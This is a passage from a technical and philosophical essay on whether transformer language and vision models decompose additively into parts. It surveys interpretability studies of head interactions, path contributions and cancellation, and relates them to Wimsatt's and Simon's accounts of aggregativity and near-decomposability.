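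Chen and colleagues then search a model in both directions, by noising and by denoising. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches must use matching cutoffs, because if one keeps more edges than the other, some additive edges will appear in only one result and get the wrong label. They compute a misalignment score to check for this. They report that OR gates in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths for different functions that are all necessary. The backup heads of GPT-2 small fit the OR pattern, since disabling eleven heads together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from disabling them separately (1.30 against 0.67).

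The labels indicate whether components interact, but not how strongly. Depending on the cutoffs, a sender whose interaction is a tenth of its separate effect can receive the same label as one whose interaction equals its whole effect.

### Whole groups of heads

Effects can look much more additive when researchers change large groups of components. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to favour words that appeared in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. It sorts attention heads into a global group, which matters for every kind of relation tested, and two smaller sets for particular families and subtypes of relations. One experiment combines 40 global heads with 20 from each of the other sets.

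The researchers fitted two regressions to the effects of their interventions on the margin between answers. An additive model, with one term per group, explained 57.2% of the variance, and adding every interaction term raised this to 57.8%. The two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.995. The researchers treat the additive model as a good functional approximation of how the effects combine, not as a factorization of the transformer's internals.

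The small gain from the interaction terms is evidence only that interactions are small on average, because the regression estimates one interaction between each pair of groups for all prompts. If two groups had an interaction of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the estimate would be zero, and the interactions would be part of the 42% of the variance that neither model explains. Grouping also hides interactions between members of the same group. If researchers always disabled the eleven heads of GPT-2 small together, they would measure a single effect of 1.30 and could not tell that the heads back each other up.

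### Dividing a joint effect among paths

Another approach assigns every interaction to particular paths, so that nothing remains outside the sum. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, begin with a baseline input and move in a straight line to the actual input. At each step they multiply the derivatives along a path, and they add up these products over the whole line. For a path through units i₀, i₁, …, i_L, with A^l as the activations in layer l and α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the contribution is

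C = ∫₀¹ (∂A^L/∂A^{L−1}) ⋯ (∂A¹/∂A⁰) (∂A⁰/∂α) dα

where each derivative concerns the two units that the path connects. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in output between baseline and input. A head's contribution is the sum over the paths that pass through it, so heads, neurons and paths all add up to the same total. The path expansion of an attention-only model needs frozen attention patterns to be exact, whereas this sum is exact for the unfrozen network, apart from small numerical errors in the integral.

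Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that computes d = a + b − ab. The inputs a and b each reach d directly and also through a unit c, which supplies the product. When a and b are both 1, the output is 1. Patching a path means giving it the baseline input of zero. The table compares the contributions with the results of two ways of patching paths one at a time.

| Path | Contribution | Effect of patching only this path | Effect of leaving only this path unpatched |
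|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Patching one path at a time counts the product twice, because removing either path through c removes the whole product. Patching all paths but one never counts it, because the product needs both inputs. The contributions split the product equally between the two paths. In this network, the contributions equal the Shapley values, which average a path's effect over every possible combination of the other paths.

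For inputs of 0 and 1, a + b − ab is an OR gate. Noising misses an OR gate because, when b is present, a adds 1 directly and subtracts 1 through c, so removing a from both paths leaves the output unchanged.

The network is not additive even though the contributions sum exactly, because the product depends on a and b jointly. It is split equally between them because the integral follows a straight line from zero. Liu and colleagues stress that the choice of baseline changes the question being answered, and that a path's contributions under two baselines may differ.

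They also applied the method to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies photographs, using the average ImageNet picture as the baseline. They chose two blocks at a time and sorted the paths by whether they pass through one of the 12 heads in each block or bypass them. For 50 pictures of pill bottles, the contributions summed to within 0.2% of the true change in output. For three other classes, the largest gap was 1.1%.

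In blocks 3 and 9, paths that used a head in only one of the two blocks contributed most, and the 144 pairs of heads together contributed little. These shares depended heavily on which two blocks were chosen. For blocks 1 and 10, almost all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both blocks. For blocks 1 and 5, and for blocks 5 and 10, the largest share came from paths through the heads of block 5 alone.

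The small total for pairs of heads includes larger positive and negative contributions that mostly cancel. In blocks 1 and 5, they left a small remainder in all four classes. Elhage and colleagues similarly found that virtual heads had a small marginal effect in a two-layer language model, but they froze the attention patterns. Liu and colleagues' derivatives also include an earlier head's influence on where a later head attends.

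Liu and colleagues examined cancellation more closely in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. One neuron was often active on pictures of a 3 but contributed little to the score for 3, because strong positive and negative paths downstream of it cancelled. They also patched the neuron's 100 strongest paths in 3,001 contexts, each a choice of which other neurons in the layer to reset to the baseline. Often, a path's effect varied across contexts by far more than its average differed from the path's contribution. This variation is a direct sign of non-additivity, since a path in an additive network would have the same effect in every context.

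### Cancellation and changes of sign

Cancellation between paths is easy to confuse with interaction. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measures cancellation with the ratio

R = (Σ t)² / Σ t²

where the t are the signed contributions of different paths to a small change in the output. For contributions of 3 and −2, R is 1/13, or 0.08, and the normalized cross-term between them is 2 · 3 · (−2)/13 = −0.92. Yet the two effects simply add up to 1. They would have no interaction at all in the sense of the four-term formula. Because Shu uses first-order effects, the contributions add exactly by construction.

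Shu sorts the paths through transformer blocks into those that bypass both the attention and MLP layers, those that use only one of the two, and mixed paths that use both. If the ratio R is below 1, the paths cancel on balance. In ViT-B/16, R was 0.284 for changes derived from edits to a picture's background. The cross-term between attention-only and mixed paths was negative in all three transformers tested: −0.157 in ViT-B/16, −0.262 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.332 in Llama-3.2-1B. These numbers depend on how one groups the paths. When Shu divided the same total effect in ViT-B/16 between early and late blocks instead of between attention and MLP layers, R rose from 0.284 to 0.409.

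Scores for paths and edges can also change sign between inputs. In ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues found patterns of contributions from pairs of heads that were positive for some pictures of a class and negative for others. Positive and negative scores can cancel in an average over many samples, so a search that ranks edges by average score may drop a connection that is strong on each sample.

A change of sign does not prove that a model is non-additive. An edge score usually multiplies a slope by a difference in activation, and that difference can change sign with the baseline even in a linear model. In the function y = 2x, an input of 1 contributes +2 relative to a baseline of 0 and −4 relative to a baseline of 3. When Liu and colleagues changed the baseline for the neuron from their digit network, nearly all of its 1,000 strongest paths reversed sign on a few pictures, because the neuron's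 activation on those pictures lay between its activations on the two baselines.

Making the same change in two contexts gives stronger evidence. Shu presented the same question to Qwen2.5 in two ways, both with "red" and "blue" as the possible answers, and added an identical vector to the output of an attention layer each time. The mean effect on the model's choice was +0.0065 logits in one case and −0.0018 in the other. An additive function would have given the same effect in both. But the effects are very small and come from only 52 pairs of names.

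### Routing and values

For an attention head, the interaction comes from the product of the attention pattern P and the values V. If both change, the output changes by

Δ(PV) = (ΔP)V + P(ΔV) + (ΔP)(ΔV)

In the earlier example of a head that attends to two positions, changing only the routing contributes 0.38, changing only the value contributes 1, and the interaction contributes 0.76.

*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) uses the version of this rule for very small changes, δ(PV) = (δP)V + P(δV), in which the interaction vanishes. The researchers updated the derivative of either the routing term or the value term inside a larger linear map and kept the rest of the map fixed. They used the map to construct changes to the model's internal state, then ran the model to see how it responded. On 32 groups of prompts about binding (which attribute belongs to which item), updating the routing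 term gave a lower normalized error than updating the value term in GPT-2 (by 0.071) and Qwen2.5 (by 0.010), while updating the value term gave a lower error in Llama 3.2 (by 0.017).

The Llama result came almost entirely from one prompt layout. The difference was −0.032 with the relevant tokens at positions 2 and 8, but −0.001 with them at positions 7 and 11, where the confidence interval included zero. The layout, as well as the model, therefore affects which term matters more.

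Each update also recomputes the term's coefficient, so the routing version includes new values of V and the value version includes new attention weights. Any effect that needs both changes can therefore influence either version, so the comparison does not measure the interaction separately.

### Parameter components that share neurons

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of many simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The method trains these subcomponents so that only a few matter on any given input. Removing the others, in any combination, should leave the output nearly unchanged, and an adversarial procedure searches for the combinations that change it most. This is a demanding test of joint changes, but it covers only the subcomponents that don't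 matter on that input. The ones that do matter can still interact through the neurons.

To estimate where this could happen, Bushnaq and colleagues compute a score for each pair of subcomponents c and c′ of an MLP's input matrix:

I_{c,c′} = (Σ_i |U_ic| |U_ic′| / Σ_i |U_ic|²) × (Σ |s_c| |s_c′| / Σ |s_c|²)

U_ic is the weight from subcomponent c to neuron i, and s_c is the subcomponent's activation at a token, multiplied by an estimate of how necessary it is there. The sums involving s run over many tokens. The score is high if the two subcomponents feed the same neurons and are strongly active at the same tokens. Each subcomponent has a score of 1 with itself.

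The score need not be symmetric. Suppose c has weights of 2 and 1 to two neurons, c′ has weights of 0 and 1 to the same neurons, and both components always have an activation of 1. Then I_{c,c′} is 1/5 and I_{c′,c} is 1, because the shared neuron receives a small part of c's output and all of c′'s.

A high score means that an interaction is possible. In this example, the shared neuron receives 1 from each subcomponent. If it is a ReLU, the interaction is 0 with a bias of 0 and 1 with a bias of −1, but the scores are the same in both cases.

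Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In its first MLP layer, most scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large scores were between subcomponents that their clustering method had already grouped into one larger component, or involved a small set of subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second MLP layer had many more large scores, which the researchers think may mean their decomposition of that layer went wrong.

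They also give a theoretical reason to expect few interactions. If one MLP layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and also computes with the months of the year, interference between the two could produce wrong answers, so training should discourage that interference. The argument is plausible for unrelated tasks but doesn't apply to subcomponents that cooperate on one task. Bushnaq and colleagues say their measure is crude and doesn't quantify how much the interactions affect the model's output.

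### Why the results have no common scale

A natural question is what fraction of a transformer's computation is non-additive. One way to compare the studies is to ask what each measure would show for a model whose components had no interactions at all:

| Study | Result | Value without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Normalized error of about 0.4 one layer after a change | Could be above 0, because transcoders also make errors |
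| Chen and colleagues | A label for each edge | All edges in ADDER gates |
| *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* | R² higher by 0.006 with interaction terms | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Small net contribution from pairs of heads, with larger parts that cancel | Could still show cancellation |
| Shu | Cross-terms from −0.157 to −0.332 between attention-only and mixed paths | Could be far from 0 |
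| Bushnaq and colleagues | Most scores well below 1 in the first MLP layer | Could be above 0 |

Only the gate labels and the gain in R² would settle at a fixed value. The gate labels have no size. The gain in R² is a share of the variance across interventions and prompts, so converting it into logits requires knowing how much the effects varied. The overlap scores of Bushnaq and colleagues do not involve the output, so no conversion factor exists for them.

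The baseline and the size of the change matter as much as the units. Take a + b − ab again, with both inputs starting at 0. If each rises to 0.1, the joint effect is 0.19 and the interaction is −0.01, about 5% of the joint effect in magnitude. If each rises to 1, the joint effect is 1 and the interaction is −1, or 100%. The same function can therefore look nearly additive or far from additive, depending on the size of the change. Among these studies, Liu and colleagues move from an average picture to a real one, Shu measures responses to very small changes, and Ameisen and colleagues sometimes push features to several times their original strength with the opposite sign.

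The studies also use different models, from a four-layer language model to a vision transformer, and change different parts of them. The near-additive result for groups of heads and the strong backup effect in GPT-2 small both come from attention heads in language models. These results are compatible because the first is an average over large groups, while the second concerns a few heads that do the same job.

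Comparing figures across models would require running the same experiment on each one, with the same kinds of components, prompts and output measure. Noising and denoising each component would be enough to measure its interaction with everything else that differs between two prompts. This takes two new runs per component, plus one normal and one corrupted run shared by all components.

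## Does non-additivity defeat the claim that a transformer comes apart into pieces?

The components of a transformer interact, but existing measurements don't show how much overall. Whether this refutes the claim that a transformer can be separated into parts depends on what people infer from path expansion. Researchers who use the method have claimed less than one might expect.

Elhage and colleagues claim that the path terms of a one-layer attention-only model are independent and "additively combine to create model behavior". They do not extend the claim to full transformers. They write that an earlier head's effect on where a later head attends does not reduce to another path, and that an MLP layer's activation function stops the expansion. Even for the one-layer model, they hesitate to say they "understand" it. They compare their understanding to that of a giant linear regression from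 its weights, or of a large database from knowing what a query does. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the model contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a more ambitious goal for the field, which is to have "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". An edge is globally valid if it holds on every input. They add that their own attribution graphs fall short because the graphs are valid only locally.

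Neither group claims that the components of a full model are additively independent, and that claim would be false. For example, when a ReLU neuron needs two heads to reach its threshold, neither head affects the neuron's output without the other. The open question is whether a sum that is exact on one prompt, together with some account of the interactions, counts as decomposing the model.

### What an exact sum on one prompt proves

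Additivity is cheap once we allow freezing. Take any function f that gives zero for a zero input, however irregular it is elsewhere. For a nonzero vector x, define the matrix

M(x) = f(x)xᵀ / (xᵀx)

Multiplying M(x) by x gives exactly f(x). If x is a sum a + b, we can freeze M at this input and split the output exactly into Ma and Mb. Suppose f returns 10 for the input (3, 4). Then M is (1.2, 1.6), and the output splits into 3.6 from the first entry and 6.4 from the second. Every function that returns 10 at this input gets the same split, even one that looks up its answers in a table of random numbers. An exact sum on one input is therefore no evidence of how a function works.

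Freezing a transformer is less trivial than the construction above, where every entry of M can change with the input, because much of the model stays the same from prompt to prompt. In a frozen attention-only model, the OV circuits are fixed, and only the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales come from the particular run. On a ten-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 7,920 attention weights and 250 scales, while its OV circuits have about 14 million fixed parameters. Freezing the activation functions as well takes another 368,640 numbers, one for each neuron at each position. So the reply works well for attention but less well for MLP layers, where a frozen account needs far more numbers from the run it is meant to explain.

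Even when the frozen sum is exact and uses the model's real weights, it can leave out the part of the computation a reader wants to understand, because that part may be in the recorded numbers. In induction, the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" acts entirely through the attention weights, so the frozen sum contains only the copying of "Sally".

### Aggregative over paths but not over heads

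In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006) calls a property of a system aggregative, or nothing more than the sum of the parts' contributions, if it meets four conditions. The property must stay the same when one rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones. Adding or removing parts must change at most its amount. Regrouping the parts must make no difference to it, and the parts must neither help nor hinder one another in producing it. Mass meets all four conditions however one divides the system, but volume does not, since salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the two did separately.

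A property may be aggregative over one division into parts but not over another. In an attention-only model with frozen patterns and scales, a logit is aggregative over paths, because one can freely reorder, regroup or drop the terms of the sum. It is not aggregative over heads. In the earlier model with one number in the stream, deleting the two heads separately reduced the output by 4 and 9, but deleting both reduced it by 10.

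Even this failure of additivity depends on how one measures the output. The 12 in that example is 2 × 1.5 × 4. Deleting the first head divides the output by 1.5, deleting the second divides it by 4, and deleting both divides it by 6, so the two effects add exactly on a logarithmic scale. Wimsatt describes a similar case, a chain of amplifiers whose total amplification is the product of the individual amplifications. He counts it as aggregative because the exponents add and perceived loudness grows with the exponent.

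Such results no longer hold if the amplifiers are wired partly in parallel, because their order then matters. Order also matters in a simple chain once the signal leaves the limited range over which real amplifiers are linear. The logarithmic shortcut fails for attention heads even in a linear chain, because heads multiply by matrices, and the product of two matrices usually depends on their order.

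*Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997) recommends its four conditions for aggregativity as criteria for choosing a decomposition. Paths do well by that standard, which is a reason to prefer them to heads as the parts of a transformer. But we can't remove a path from a running model the way we can remove a head, because each head belongs to many paths. Wimsatt also describes a characteristic error in which scientists obtain nearly aggregative behaviour under special circumstances and later forget that it depended on them.

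Wimsatt's main example is the biologist Richard Levins's model of the fitness of an organism that meets several environments in turn. One of Levins's formulas averages the fitnesses, weighting each by its environment's share p_i. The other raises each fitness to the power p_i and multiplies the results. For equal shares of two environments with fitnesses of 1 and 0.25, the first formula gives 0.625 and the second 0.5. Both formulas look aggregative because neither depends on the order of the environments, but that independence comes from approximations made in deriving them. Wimsatt writes, "The models are aggregative all right, but the phenomena aren't." The path expansion of a full transformer can be misread in the same way, because the equation is a plain sum and the conditions that make it a sum appear only in its derivation.

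### Explaining the pattern, then the flow

The main defence of freezing is that it divides the work into two steps. Ameisen and colleagues describe these as explaining what the model does given its attention patterns, and explaining why it attends where it does.

In the earlier example of a head that attends to two positions, one component raised an attention weight and another raised the value that weight multiplies. If we remove the first component and redo both steps, we get the correct output. The two-step account predicts the output in every case where we redo both steps, and its predictions go wrong only when someone changes the input and recomputes the flow but not the attention pattern. The account gives no rule for dividing the joint gain between the two components, but that is true of any product.

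The explanations of attention patterns end at the first layer, where the patterns depend only on the tokens and their positions. A pattern in the last layer of GPT-2 small depends on residual streams that the eleven earlier layers produced, and these streams depend on each layer's own attention patterns. The model has 144 patterns on any prompt, one per head, and each needs explaining only once, however many of the 2.3 × 10^13 paths run through it.

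The two-step account is thus a legitimate decomposition in the structural sense, even though effects do not add. But it is mostly unfinished. An attribution graph with frozen attention describes only the flow, and Kamath and colleagues' method for explaining attention accounts for the scores but not the softmax that follows.

### When the interactions become terms of their own

A sum that includes terms for pairs of contributions is still a decomposition. Attention scores before softmax and bilinear MLP layers can both be written this way. If terms for groups of any size are allowed, even a ReLU neuron has an exact sum, so the existence of one is not informative by itself. Such a sum explains something only if it needs terms for small groups alone and those terms mean the same thing on different prompts. A bilinear layer meets both conditions, but a ReLU layer can fail both, because a neuron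 may activate only when three heads contribute together, and its interactions depend on what else is in the residual stream.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a method for splitting a network's parameters into a sum of components. According to the paper, a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but fails to "carve the network at its joints". The method therefore looks for components that add up to the original parameters, and for the fewest that can reproduce the network's behaviour on its training data. Components that add up as parameters can still interact in their effects, as Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents can when they share neurons.

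Even pair terms may be too numerous to read, and Ameisen and colleagues warn of a "quadratic explosion" when one expands attention scores in features. They met a similar problem when they looked for edges that hold on every prompt. One transcoder feature influences another partly through a direct path along the residual stream. This part of the influence is the source's activation times the virtual weight, which is the dot product of the source's summed decoder vectors with the target's encoder. Virtual weights do not change from prompt to prompt, so they are natural candidates for edges that hold on every prompt.

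Because millions of features share one stream, almost every pair has some virtual weight between them, and that weight can be large even if the two features are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues then multiplied each weight by the source feature's average activation, with tokens counting more when the target was more active. A weight of 5 between features that never occur together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.5 becomes 1 if the average is 2. After this correction, many more of the connections made sense.

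The corrected weights depend on the text used to compute the averages, so they describe the model only on that kind of text. They also handle suppression badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the correction discards the important connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues had more success on a narrow domain, using only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers below 100. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable.

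The units have a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature that simply promotes that word would be active on all twelve, but they found no such feature. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features appeared to become narrower as the transcoder grew. So far, researchers have achieved global validity on small, well-defined tasks. The interactions and the choice of units are both obstacles, and fixing one would not fix the other.

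### Strong interactions inside groups, weak ones between them

A system can have many interactions and still be easy to divide if most of them are weak. Simon (1962) gave this idea its standard form in *The Architecture of Complexity*, which calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good insulation between the rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the next has two at 0 and 20. Within hours the cubicles of the first room settle near 20 degrees and those of the second near 10. Over days both rooms drift towards 15. Simon concludes from cases like this that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate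 way in the long run. Once the cubicles in each room are at about the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

For a transformer, we could measure the interaction term for each pair of components. The model would be nearly decomposable if we could group the components so that the large terms were all within groups and the terms between groups were small. Simon's two propositions would not follow automatically, because they concern systems that change over time, whereas a transformer makes one pass through a fixed number of layers. But the idea of dependence "in an aggregate way" fits LayerNorm well, since its scale is a single number for the whole stream. This dependence is simple in form but not always weak, as the errors from freezing GPT-2 small's final scale show.

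Heads may be only weakly coupled. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head works in a small part of the residual stream, between a tenth and a hundredth of its dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces. But in GPT-2 small, each head can write to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. Only 12 such subspaces fit without overlap, and the model has 144 heads. Overlap is even harder to avoid for neurons, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

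Weak interactions can add up to a large effect unless they are few or cancel. Suppose that removing any one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads lowers some logit by 1, and that every pair of heads has an interaction of size 0.01. There are 10,296 pairs, so if the interactions all have the same sign, they sum to about 103, compared with 144 for the separate effects. If their signs are random, the sum is typically about 1 in size. The average size of an interaction is therefore not enough to determine whether the model is nearly decomposable. We also need to know the signs and whether the large interactions cluster.

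The evidence is compatible with clustering but does not establish it. The heads that complete sentences with the right name strongly back each other up, as members of one subsystem might. In the regression on large groups of heads, interaction terms gave almost no gain. These results come from different experiments, and no one has sorted a whole model's components into blocks in this way.

*Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, objects that Simon's original paper leaves out nonlinearity, which makes it hard to disentangle the influences of connected subsystems. For transformers, this objection applies only to nonlinear steps that join subsystems, such as a neuron that takes input from two of them or a softmax in which they compete. A nonlinear step inside one subsystem creates no interaction with the others, just as u² + v² has no interaction between u and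 v. The number of joining steps a given prompt involves has to be measured.

### Parts that work together without adding up

A system can have parts even when their effects do not add at all. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of the parts oscillates alone, so no part contributes a share of the oscillation. But engineers can calculate its frequency and amplitude from the properties of the parts and how they are connected. Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organized, and he holds that such a property can still be fully explained in terms of those parts.

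Levins called systems like the oscillator "composed." One can specify each part completely by studying it alone, and the parts affect the signal passing through them without changing how the other parts respond. He contrasted composed systems with evolved ones, whose subsystems developed together, so it may be hard even to decide what the subsystems are.

*Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) draws a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* calls the book the earliest clear statement of the new mechanism, a movement in philosophy that explains systems through their parts and organization. In what the book calls a component system, each part's own properties mostly determine what it does, so one can study the parts separately and then ask how they fit together. In an integrated system, the organization of the whole helps determine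 what each part does, so studying the parts alone is misleading. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel describes the corresponding research strategy, in which scientists first work out which tasks the system must perform and then look for the parts that perform them.

A trained transformer has features of both types. As a piece of engineering, it is a component system. A head's matrices fix its response to any input, so other components can affect that response only by changing the input. Within one pass, information moves only forward through the layers, so the model lacks the feedback loops that connect the parts of many living things. But training adjusted all the components at once, and the roles they acquired can depend on one another. GPT-2 small's backup heads contribute more when the name movers are missing, even though the backup heads' matrices stay the same. A researcher who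 studied these heads only in the intact model would underestimate them.

Induction is a favourable case. The previous-token head performs a simple operation that we can describe without mentioning the second head, and the second head's matching rule is visible in its weights. Together the heads do something that neither does alone, and we can say exactly how. The ReLU neuron with two inputs is just as easy to describe, as a conjunction. In both cases the structural claim holds even though the additive claim fails.

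*Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* argues that most complex biological systems are subject to global constraints, and that their parts behave differently in different contexts, in ways that violate both localization and decomposition. Transformers have global constraints too, since attention weights must sum to one and LayerNorm fixes the length of what each layer reads. But these constraints have known formulas, which a description of the model can include as rules connecting the parts. Decomposition would face a more serious difficulty if the role of nearly every part changed with nearly every prompt. Experiments on a few heads and a few tasks cannot rule this out for large models.

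A failure of near-decomposability might also mean that researchers have looked for the wrong kind of module. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends studying isolated parts of a pathway and argues that near-decomposability is the wrong standard of modularity for pathways. Transformer researchers have more freedom than biochemists because they can choose among heads, neurons, transcoder features and parameter components, or change the architecture. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) recommends changing the architecture, arguing that the more extensively a system supports localisation, the more mechanistically interpretable it is.

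Recent work on what counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network does not settle this question. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose that explanations should concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes and be open to refutation. They do not list additivity. A frozen graph can meet the last requirement, because researchers can test it by intervening in the original model, but it traces causes only as far as its recorded quantities.

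*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation may guide empirical work on decomposition. Additivity could easily become such an assumption, because sums are easy to compute and draw even when their terms make little sense alone, as in the "ACETYLCHOLIN" example.
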